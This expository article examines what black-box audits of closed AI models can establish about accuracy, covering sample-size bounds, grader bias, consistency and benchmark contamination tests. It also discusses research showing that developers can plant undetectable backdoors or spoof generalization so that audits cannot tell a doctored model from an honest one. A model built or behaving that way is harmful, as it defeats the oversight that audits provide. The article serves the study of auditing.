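# Auditing closed AI models for generalization: what black-box testing can and cannot establish

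## What an outside auditor can see, and what there is to find out

The companies behind the strongest AI models mostly keep the models and their training data secret and sell access over the internet, where a customer sends a question and gets back an answer. The company has presumably measured how often its model is right on questions it was not trained on. A buyer, regulator or researcher who wants to check this independently has to test the model from outside, which is usually called black-box auditing. Some of this work is ordinary statistics, but some of it is impossible for any test that finishes in a reasonable time, under assumptions that most cryptographers accept. Which of these an auditor faces depends on what they can see and what they want to know.

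### Memorizing and generalizing

Developers train a model by running a program on a large set of examples, the training data, and adjusting the program's internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs match the examples well. *Training error* is the share of those examples that the finished model still gets wrong. A low training error is weak evidence of anything else, because a program can reach zero by storing the examples.

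To ask about other inputs, one has to say which other inputs. The standard device is a probability distribution D, which gives every possible input its chance of turning up. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use the example of a bank that buys a loan-approval model from an outside firm. There D describes the applications that the bank expects to receive. The *population accuracy* of a model f is the probability that f is right on one random input from D:

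acc(f, D) = Pr[ f(x) is the correct answer for x ], with x drawn at random from D.

*Generalization* means accuracy on inputs from D that the model did not train on. When the training examples make up only a tiny share of D, this is practically the same as accuracy on all of D.

A model's training error can differ from both its error on unseen inputs and its error on the whole population. Suppose the inputs are the 10,000 four-digit strings from 0000 to 9999, all equally likely, and the correct answer is "even" if the digits add up to an even number and "odd" if not. The training sample holds 100 different strings, 50 of each kind. Model A is a lookup table of those 100 strings and answers "even" to everything else. Model B adds the digits. Both score 100% on the training sample. On the other 9,900 strings, B is always right, while A is right on 4,950, or half, which is no better than random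 guessing. A's population accuracy is (100 + 4,950) / 10,000, or 50.5%.

Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2022), in *Spoofing Generalization*, study this kind of pair, in which one model fits only its training sample and the other is accurate everywhere. They call it trivial to tell the two apart when there is plenty of fresh data, meaning labelled test cases drawn independently of the model and of everything that shaped it. In the toy case, twenty random strings are enough, because A gets all twenty right only about once in a million attempts. Their theorem is about auditors who cannot get new cases. A dishonest developer can fool these auditors by building a useless model that no efficient test can tell from an accurate one, which the paper calls spoofing.

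### What the auditor gets to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into kinds whose names are now standard. The table gives the version of them that matters for accuracy. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at each step.

| What the auditor gets | Usual name | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
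| Answers to inputs of the auditor's choice | Black-box | Running test sets; hunting for failures by hand |
| Answers, plus the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens | Grey-box (one form of it) | Finer measurements; searches that the probabilities guide |
| The full model, including weights or code | White-box | Systematic search for failures, study of the internals, further training |
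| Training data | Outside-the-box (one form of it) | Looking for test questions that the model trained on |

Access to training data is separate from the other levels of access. An auditor can have a model's weights without its training data, or the reverse. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, point out that the data alone reveals very little about a model's behaviour, since developers can train many different models on the same data, with different accuracy. They also give the strictest definition of black-box access, in which the auditor chooses inputs x₁ to x_N and observes only the outputs f(x₁) to f(x_N).

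An ordinary customer of a leading model usually gets its text output and not much more. Several companies document token probabilities as a feature. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* allows up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, though many models don't support this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that customers can get probabilities only with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no setting for that. Anthropic offers an interface to the Claude models for software written to OpenAI's format, but its guide *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says the field for probabilities is "always empty". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's forum, one developer complained that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities,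 although Gemini 2.5 Flash had. That is a single user's report, and Google may see it differently. The best count comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which surveyed OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned probabilities.

A customer learns almost nothing about the training data. But OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, which is useful for writing questions about later events.

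Specialist testers get more access, but it is still limited. When the evaluation group METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model and a version without its safeguards, both through the same kind of remote interface. It also provided the model's raw reasoning text, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire, but METR does not list weights or training data among the materials it received. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information.

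Outside auditors seem to be limited to roughly this level of access as a rule. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, which the paper defines to include raw reasoning text. Time is also short. Evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the EU's code of practice considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, source code and training data as "highly limited", and all access as being at the developer's discretion. Legal powers to demand more access are a separate matter.

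The system behind the interface may also change. *LLMbench* (2026) warns that providers routinely update weights, safety filters and request-routing rules without changing the version name or publishing a full list of changes. OpenAI offers dated snapshots of many models, including GPT-5.5, which helps, but it does not guarantee the same output twice for the same request. If a model's output is partly random, population accuracy has to mean the probability of a correct answer over both the random draw of the input and the randomness in the output. An audit result applies only to the version the auditor tested that day.

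### Four questions about accuracy

"Is the model accurate?" can mean at least four things. Suppose a model C adds digits correctly in the toy task, except on the 100 strings that begin with 00, which it always gets wrong.

**Average accuracy on a distribution the auditor can sample.** This is the population accuracy defined above, and C's is 99%. An auditor with black-box access can estimate it if they can draw fresh cases and know the right answers. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about their bank, which can check a claimed accuracy fairly easily by testing the model on held-out data.

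**Accuracy on subgroups.** This is the same quantity as before, except that the strings are drawn only from the part of D that lies in the group. On strings that begin with 00, C scores zero. An auditor who tests 200 random strings will see about two from this group and will have no particular reason to connect the mistakes. To find the pattern, someone has to suspect the group or go looking for it.

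C fails the requirement of **correctness on every input**, and so would a model that gets a single string wrong out of 10,000. That model has a population accuracy of 99.99%, and a test of 1,000 random strings would miss the error about nine times in ten. Cen and Alur write this kind of requirement as a cap on the *maximum* loss over a set of inputs, whereas a requirement on average accuracy caps the mean loss. An auditor can test all 10,000 strings. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible twenty-token inputs, which is too many to test, and nobody has the right answers to compare its outputs with.

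**Accuracy in deployment.** Suppose C is deployed in an office where half of the strings begin with 00. Its accuracy there is 50%. C hasn't changed, and the auditor's figure of 99% was correct for D, but the inputs now come from a different distribution, D′. This difference is called distribution shift.

So the same model gets 99%, zero, "no" and 50%, and all four results are correct. Only correctness on every input would have settled the rest, and only if deployment brought no inputs outside the set under test. A high average guarantees much less. If the model scores 99% on D, it must score at least 98% on a group that makes up half of D, but it could get any score on a group that makes up 1% of D.

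Much of the argument over black-box auditing mixes these questions up. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur hold that it is often sufficient. Both can be right, because they largely address different questions. Casper and colleagues draw much of their evidence from failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's answers) and inputs crafted by an adversary. These failures bear on whether a model is correct on every input. Cen and Alur defend querying with examples such as performance on an outlier population or unequal treatment of different races, which concern averages over groups that the auditor can name in advance.

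Some of the disagreement remains. Casper and colleagues also object that a developer who learns what the tests are can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying fault, a problem that affects average accuracy as much as any other measure. Cen and Alur count it as a benefit of black-box audits that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true only for the inputs the auditors tested, and only if the company serves auditors and customers the same model. The audit also doesn't establish which inputs customers will send.

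### What it means for two models to look the same

Claims that a bad model "cannot be told apart" from a good one need a definition, and cryptography has one. Picture two sources of models, P and Q. P might produce honestly trained models and Q doctored ones. Each depends on a size parameter n, for instance the length in bits of a secret key that the doctoring uses. An audit is an algorithm A that takes in a model and outputs 1 for "suspicious" or 0 for "fine". Its *distinguishing advantage* is

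| Pr[ A outputs 1 on a model from Pₙ ] − Pr[ A outputs 1 on a model from Qₙ ] |.

An audit that flags 80% of doctored models and 30% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.5, the difference between the two rates. If a fair coin decides which source the model comes from, an auditor using a test with advantage ε can identify the source with probability 1/2 + ε/2. That probability is 75% in this example and 50%, the same as guessing, when the advantage is zero.

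P and Q are *computationally indistinguishable* if every algorithm that runs in polynomial time, with random choices allowed, has a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Goldwasser and colleagues call a quantity negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is smaller than 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. This cutoff is useful because an auditor can build up a small advantage by repetition. With advantage ε, roughly 1/ε² independent samples are enough for a reliable verdict, and for a negligible ε that number grows faster than any polynomial. The definition applies both to black-box algorithms, which can only query the model, and to white-box algorithms, which get its complete description.

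*Statistical indistinguishability* is the same condition with the time limit removed: no algorithm at all has more than a negligible advantage. This is a much stronger property. Consider a program that stretches a random string of n bits into one of 2n bits. It can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible long strings, so an algorithm with unlimited time could run the program on every short string and recognize its output almost without error. If the program is a good one, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this. Its output is then computationally indistinguishable from true randomness but statistically very far from it. The impossibility results for auditors that rest on cryptography are about computational indistinguishability. In these results, the good model and the bad one do differ, but an auditor could not find the difference in any feasible amount of time.

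Two tools recur in those results. One is the *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given the output for a random input, every polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is the textbook candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem.

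A *digital signature* scheme gives its owner a private key for signing messages and everyone else a public key for checking the signatures. Even a forger who has seen signatures on many messages of their own choosing has only a negligible chance of signing a new one. If one-way functions exist, so do signature schemes. A program can then contain the public key and use it to recognize signed inputs that someone reading the code has no practical way to make.

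With these tools, one can prove statements about all efficient tests at once. If ten detection methods find nothing wrong with a model, that is evidence only about those ten, and an eleventh may succeed. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues describe the empirical literature on hidden backdoors as liable to become a cat-and-mouse game, with each side announcing a better trick. A proof by reduction shows how to turn any efficient test that works, including one nobody has thought of yet, into an efficient method for forging signatures or reversing a one-way function. Anyone who believes that such a method is infeasible has to accept that no such test exists.

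The proof depends on that belief, and Moitra and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest theorem relies on "some uncertain cryptographic assumptions". The proof also concerns models that someone built to deceive, and it does not estimate how many such models are on sale.

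## Measuring accuracy with fresh test cases

None of these obstacles affects an auditor who can draw fresh data and only wants to know the model's average accuracy. If the model stays fixed and the auditor tests it on n independent fresh cases, the share it gets right will probably be close to its population accuracy. How close depends on n, not on the model's size or what the company keeps secret.

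### Why the model's internals drop out

Give the model 1 point for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. Write p for its population accuracy and p̂ for its average score on the n cases. The auditor drew the cases independently of the model and of each other, so the scores behave like n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how far such an average can stray from p:

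Pr[ |p̂ − p| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Here t is the margin of error. The weights and training data affect the scores only through p, which does not appear on the right-hand side, so the same guarantee holds for a lookup table and for the largest language model.

This guarantee does not cover scores on the training examples, because the developer chose the weights to fit those examples. The simplest way to extend it to training scores is to require the inequality to hold at once for every model that training could have produced, which multiplies the right-hand side by the number of possible models. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights is one of 2 to the power 1.6 × 10¹³ possibilities, so a developer using this method would need more than 5 × 10¹⁶ training examples to be sure that training accuracy is within one point of population accuracy. Sharper arguments exist, but they require some knowledge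 of the model or its training. An auditor without that knowledge can get the same assurance from about 18,400 fresh cases.

In exchange, the auditor has to meet some conditions:

- The model must not depend on the test cases. The safest way is to collect them after training has ended and keep them from the developer. NIST, the US standards agency, started a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets withheld from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Contamination breaks this condition.
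- The cases must be independent of one another. Ten questions about the same document are not ten independent cases.
- They must come from the stated distribution D. An auditor who picks questions that look interesting is measuring accuracy on interesting questions.
- The answers must be right. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 98%.
- The model must stay the same throughout. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, left out Gemini 3.5 Flash because requests for it were by then going to its successor, Gemini 3.6 Flash.

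### How many cases it takes

Suppose the model gets 940 of 1,000 cases right. Setting the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality to 0.05 and solving for t gives a margin of about 1.36/√n, or 4.3 percentage points here. So the auditor can say with 95% confidence that population accuracy lies between 89.7% and 98.3%. "95% confidence" means that if many auditors followed this procedure, at least 95% of them would get an interval that contains the true value.

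The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, is narrower for the same data, from about 92.3% to 95.4%. A model with a population accuracy of 92.3% would get 940 or more right only 2.5% of the time, and one with 95.4% would get 940 or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. Hoeffding's margin is wider mainly because it allows for the worst case, an accuracy near 50%, where scores vary the most.

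| Cases | Right | Hoeffding margin (95%) | Exact binomial interval (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 13.6 points | 87.4% to 97.8% |
| 1,000 | 940 | 4.3 points | 92.3% to 95.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,400 | 1.4 points | 93.5% to 94.5% |

Estimating a model's accuracy to within g takes on the order of 1/g² cases, so a hundred times as many cases makes the margin of error only ten times smaller. Chance errors partly cancel, giving the measured accuracy a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of cases. A cleverer method of analysis would not help much. If one model is right 50% of the time and another is right 50% + g of the time, the better model gets about gn more cases right, but chance moves either count by about √n/2. The difference stands out only once n is larger than about 1/(4g²).

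Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18,400 cases to guarantee a margin of one percentage point. If the auditor is confident that accuracy is near 94%, the binomial formula requires only roughly 2,200. Either number may be a problem when experts have to write the answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 labelled legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. At that price per contract, 18,400 cases would cost about $72 million.

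Showing that failures are rare takes far fewer test cases than Hoeffding's inequality requires. If the failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1−q)ⁿ. With q = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is just under 5%, so an auditor who sees no failures in about 3,000 cases can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. In general, if there are no failures in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Using Hoeffding's inequality to estimate the rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take 1.8 million cases. Fewer cases are enough here because the variance, q(1−q), is tiny when nearly every answer is right.

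But a model has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass this test. A model that fails on 0.05% of inputs, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%. After one failure, the auditor can no longer certify the 0.1% standard with 3,000 cases, and a plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700.

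### Random outputs and related questions

Language models often give different answers to the same question. If the auditor asks each question once, this changes nothing in the mathematics, because population accuracy already averages over that randomness. Asking each question several times does help, but less than the number of answers suggests. Let s(x) be the chance that the model gets question x right. With k answers to each of n questions, the variance of the average score is

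(B + W/k) / n,

where B is the variance of s(x) from one question to the next and W is the average of s(x)(1 − s(x)), the noise within a question. More repeats shrink only the second term. In the extreme case where the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, W is zero, and 200 questions asked ten times each are worth 200 answers and not 2,000. An auditor who treats all 2,000 as independent will report a standard error √10, or about 3.2, times too small. That is close to what people find in practice. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, cites a 2024 methods note by Miller for the finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times the ones usually reported.

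Groups of related questions cause the same problem. Survey statisticians correct for it by dividing the number of answers by the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group. The result is the equivalent number of independent answers. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 2,000 answers are equivalent to about 360 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, recommends treating the question as the unit of analysis because of this problem.

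NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), the main official guidance on this, separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating every question many times removes almost all uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but generalized accuracy stays uncertain because the model might have done better or worse on other questions. In NIST's data on 22 models, some pairs differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An auditor who cares about accuracy across the population needs generalized accuracy, and can justify an estimate of it better than most benchmark developers can, because the auditor sampled the test questions from that population.

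NIST also recommends considering a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. Auditors can use such a model to decide whether to add new questions or repeat existing ones. For example, a set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks in a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. One task asks about small tables of data, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the AI models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their results varied more between questions. New questions are therefore worth more, relative to repeats, on the table task than on the logic task.

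The usual formula for a 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), needs more care with small test sets. It relies on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent quantities follow a bell curve. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the exact interval runs from 83% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of test sets with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and at smaller sizes they did worse. For independent questions, they recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval valid but wider than necessary. For small samples of grouped questions, even the standard correction for grouping failed in their simulations, and only a Bayesian model of the groups worked at every size. They do not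 dispute that the usual formula is fine with thousands of independent questions.

### Graders that make mistakes

When answers are free text, an auditor often has another language model grade them. Say the grader accepts a right answer with probability q₁ and rejects a wrong one with probability q₀. If the true accuracy is θ, the expected score is

θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the example of a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (q₀ = 0.7). This grader gives a model with a true accuracy of 94% a score of about 86%, and a model with a true accuracy of 50% a score of 60%. It understates accuracy above 75% and overstates it below. Adding test cases doesn't correct this error, because it only narrows the interval around the biased score.

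The remedy is to have people check a sample of the grader's decisions, estimate q₁ and q₀ from it, and reverse the formula:

θ = (score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Applying this correction to the score of 86.4% gives back 94%, but it also increases the uncertainty. Dividing by 0.6, the denominator in this example, makes any error in the score 1.67 times as large, and the estimates of q₁ and q₀ add their own errors. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for both sources of error. With this grader and a raw score of 30%, an interval less than ten points wide requires about 200 human-checked answers, even with unlimited test cases.

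An auditor can measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every model if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right. Lee and colleagues prove their correction valid under that assumption, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing the rates can fail badly. Fiedler measures a grader by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B. Sharing one calibration between the two models produced a confident estimate that wrongly ranked the less accurate model higher. An auditor should therefore check the grader on the audited model's own answers. If J is low, the correction above becomes unstable. In Fiedler's simulations,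 an alternative called PPI++ performed much better. It starts from the accuracy that people found in the checked sample and uses the grader's scores only to refine it. Fiedler still advises treating every estimate with more caution when J is low.

### A high average and a lower floor

An audit that meets all these conditions can still leave a customer surprised, because average accuracy does not measure consistency. Kelly and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure the difference between the two. It has 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They are grouped into 136 families, each with one question and three close variants. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

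The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, or sixteen right answers in a row. On that measure the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. A question that a model got right on five of its six tries counts as just one third, because only a third of the possible sets of four tries exclude the mistake.

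Most of that fall comes from the variants, not the repeats. The five best models average 96.9% for one try and 95.5% for four tries at the same question. Going from one question to four lowers the average to 86%. If a model's failures on the four variants were unrelated, the expected score would be 95.5% to the fourth power, or about 83%, which is close to the 86% observed. Kelly and colleagues conclude that failing one question only weakly predicts failing its variants, so the models mostly have the ability but apply it unevenly.

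Which figure matters depends on the use. For someone who asks a single question, the chance of a right answer is 97%, while a process that needs sixteen right answers in a row has a success rate closer to 86%. Models with similar average accuracy can also differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. An auditor can estimate consistency with the same statistics as before by drawing whole families at random and scoring each as one case. But this reduces the number of cases from 544 to 136, and the margin of error for GPT-6.2 Astra rises from 1.5 points to 4.3.

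The exam over-represents questions that models find hard, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one model from a small panel had failed it at least once. The scores therefore do not estimate accuracy on easy questions in general. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the questions were finished, which makes the selection less unfair to them, but the questions still aren't a random sample of what customers would ask. The questions aren't trivial for people either. Given one try at the original question in each family, people got 90.8% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the models' answers. A check with a different company's model suggested that only about 3% of the answers Gemini had marked wrong might have been acceptable. The check did not cover answers Gemini had marked right, and mistakes there would inflate the scores.

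### The model and the method that trained it

Everything so far concerns one finished model. Companies retrain and replace their models, so a regulator might prefer to approve the training method once instead of each model. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, show that evaluating a training method is much harder than evaluating one model. The error rate of a fitted model is its chance of being wrong on a new case. The error rate of a training method, for training sets of size n, is the average of that rate over all the training sets it might have received. A method with a high error rate can still produce an accurate model by chance, so one accurate model doesn't establish that the method is good.

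Luo and Barber assume a tester who cannot read the training method's code but can run it any number of times, on real, resampled or invented data. The tester has only N real examples. They require that the test certify a bad method with probability at most α, whatever the method and data distribution, and ask how often such a test can certify a good one.

For a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, a standard of "better than guessing", and α = 5%, no test can certify even a perfect method more than about 10% of the time if N is one more than n. Certifying at random 5% of the time, without looking at the data, would do half as well. The limit doubles with each further batch of n examples, to about 20%, 40% and 80%, and with five batches a perfect method can pass every time. A simple test nearly reaches these limits. It splits the data into separate batches, trains the method on each, tries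 each resulting model on one new case, and counts the mistakes. Cross-validation, which reuses the same examples in different combinations, cannot do noticeably better without further assumptions. If there is no limit to how bad a single error can be, no amount of data raises the chance of certification above α.

A method is *stable* if its predictions barely change when one training example is removed. Assuming stability allows guarantees about accuracy when there are no held-out cases, but Luo and Barber prove that it leaves the limit unchanged unless the method is so stable that every training set gives a model with practically the same error rate. In that case, testing one model is as good as testing the method.

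A tester also cannot establish stability by experiment from limited data. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, call a method stable if removing one example changes the prediction on a new input by more than ε with probability at most δ. Their proof starts with a perfectly stable method and δ = 10%. It then alters the method to produce a corrupted model whenever one unusual example is in the training set, and alters the distribution so that this example appears in slightly more than 10% of training sets of size n. The altered method is unstable, but a tester who has only n real examples will miss the unusual one almost 90% of the time and then see the same results as with the stable method. A test that may certify the unstable method at most 10% of the time can therefore certify the stable one at most 10%/0.9, or about 11%, of the time.

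This argument needs a peculiar example that the tester will never try, which is easy to arrange if inputs are real numbers. A follow-up paper, *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024), extends the argument to data with finitely many possible values and to testers with limited computing time. If real data is scarce, certifying stability essentially requires the tester to search through all possible values.

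These limits are statistical, so unlike the cryptographic results, they do not assume that any problem is hard to compute. They are also worst-case results about methods that the tester knows nothing about. Mathematicians have proved that some simple methods, such as nearest-neighbour prediction, are stable, so no test is necessary. Nobody has a comparable proof for training a large language model, and an outside auditor cannot run that training even once. When the company releases a retrained version, the auditor has to draw fresh cases and test again.

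## When test questions have leaked or been used before

New test questions are expensive to produce, so most published scores come from public tests that developers have had years to collect and train on. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to these scores, because the model may depend on the test questions. Suppose a model answers 70% of new questions correctly, but 30% of the test questions were in its training data and it answers 95% of those correctly. It scores 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 95%, or 77.5%. An auditor who sees only the score cannot tell this model from one that has seen none of the questions and answers 77.5% of new questions correctly.

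Someone with the training data could search it for the test questions, but an outsider has to rely on what the company reports, and companies often report nothing. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) cites a count from October 2024 in which only nine of 30 prominent language models came with any information about overlap between training and test data.

### How questions get into training

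Test questions leak most directly when exact copies end up in the training data. This can happen because test sets sit on public websites and developers collect training text from the web in bulk. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and base models, which have had the main round of training on text but not the later tuning. Some of these models reproduced complete test questions along with reference answers that were not in the prompt. Giving no credit for leaked questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed the ranking. That correction is harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them, but giving full credit would be too generous.

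Developers often remove training documents that share long strings of words with a test. This catches exact copies but can miss paraphrases and translations. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, measured the trace that each kind of leak leaves. They trained a small open model further on text that included 200 questions from a reading test, each repeated four times, and compared its predictions on those questions with its predictions on 200 others from the same test. On a scale set by an uncontaminated copy of the model, exact copies left a trace of 1.01, paraphrases 0.70 and questions with their words shuffled 0.44. Answers without their questions left no measurable trace. The size of the trace does not measure how many points a leak adds to the score. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), a paper on Arabic text, argues for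 detection methods that do not depend on exact wording.

A developer can also train on material in the test's format, such as thousands of multiple-choice questions, without using any question from the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave older and newer models the same extra training on such material. The newer models' advantage on two popular benchmarks largely disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from practice with the format. A model trained this way would also score higher on new questions in the same format, because it really has become more accurate on them, so this is not contamination in the strict sense. But the score does not measure the model's accuracy on questions in other formats.

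### What the tests for contamination compute

One common test gives a model the start of a question and checks whether it produces the rest. This needs only text output, so it works on closed models. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) ran the test on seven open models, using recent problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, as a control. Given the first 80% of each problem, the models completed 6.2% of the AIME 2026 problems word for word, although that contest took place after all seven models had been released. AIME problems often end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which is easy to guess. Given only the first 40% or 60%, the models completed none word for word.

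Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. Many test sets list their questions in no particular order. If that order is random, every ordering was equally likely to be published, a property statisticians call *exchangeability*. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to test whether a model has seen the published file. The test joins the questions into one long text and compares the log probability the model assigns to it with those of shuffled copies. If the model is independent of the file, the published order is equally likely to take any rank among the copies. With 99 shuffled copies, it ranks first by chance 1% of the time.

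Oren and colleagues tested the method's sensitivity by training a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20 billion tokens of text containing ten planted test sets. They used a faster version that splits each file into 50 pieces and compares orders within each piece. It detected every test set that appeared ten times or more, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model had not seen the test.) It missed all three test sets that appeared once, and detection became reliable at about four copies.

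A positive result from this test is strong evidence that the model trained on the file in its published order. It does not show how much the leak raised the model's score, and the test cannot detect training on paraphrases or a reshuffled file. The test also assumes that the published order was random. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged all but one of the models it tried. One benchmark, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps those questions together, a model can assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one without having seen the file. Closed models pose a more basic problem. The test requires the probability of text that the auditor supplies, but OpenAI's chat interface, for example, reports probabilities only for tokens that the model generates.

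*Membership inference* means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied this for models accessible only through an interface and showed that services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable. For language models, the usual evidence is the *loss*, which is low when the model gives the text a high probability. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests that the text was among them. But a nursery rhyme, a legal formula or a simple sentence can have a low loss even if the model didn't train on it.

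### The missing null

All these tests compare what the model does with what it would have done if it had not trained on the questions. Statisticians call the second half of that comparison the *null*. If x is the text in question and T(f, x) is a score such as the loss of model f on x, the false-positive rate is

Pr[ T(f, x) looks like membership ], over models f trained without x.

To estimate this probability directly, an auditor would have to train many models like the company's, each without x. Nobody outside the company knows the training data or procedure, and even one training run would cost too much. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no ordinary membership test can bound its false-positive rate on a commercial model. Better scores would not help, because the auditor still would not know what to compare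 them with.

The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts the model cannot have seen and count the false alarms. This averages over texts, whereas the false-positive rate is defined for a fixed text x and averages over models trained without it. Zhang, Das and colleagues give a small example. Suppose half of all models trained without x happen to have a loss of 0 on x, and every model has a loss of 1 on every unseen comparison text. A test that classifies low-loss texts as training data never gives a false alarm on the comparison texts, but its false-positive rate on x is 50%.

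Comparison texts also tend to differ from the suspect ones, usually because they are newer. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical audit that uses books from before 2020 as known training texts and books from after 2023 as texts known not to be in the training data. The audited system ignores its training data and always gives the same output, so it cannot leak anything. An auditor can still guess which books were in training, because vocabulary and topics reveal the date, and a careless auditor would mistake those correct guesses for evidence that the system leaks.

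Even an author's unpublished drafts, which seem a better comparison, can mislead. Zhang, Das and colleagues suppose that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the book could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. A model that was not trained on the novels will still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about him. Similarly, a model may have learned a famous test question from discussions of the test rather than from the test itself, although that also counts as contamination when measuring accuracy.

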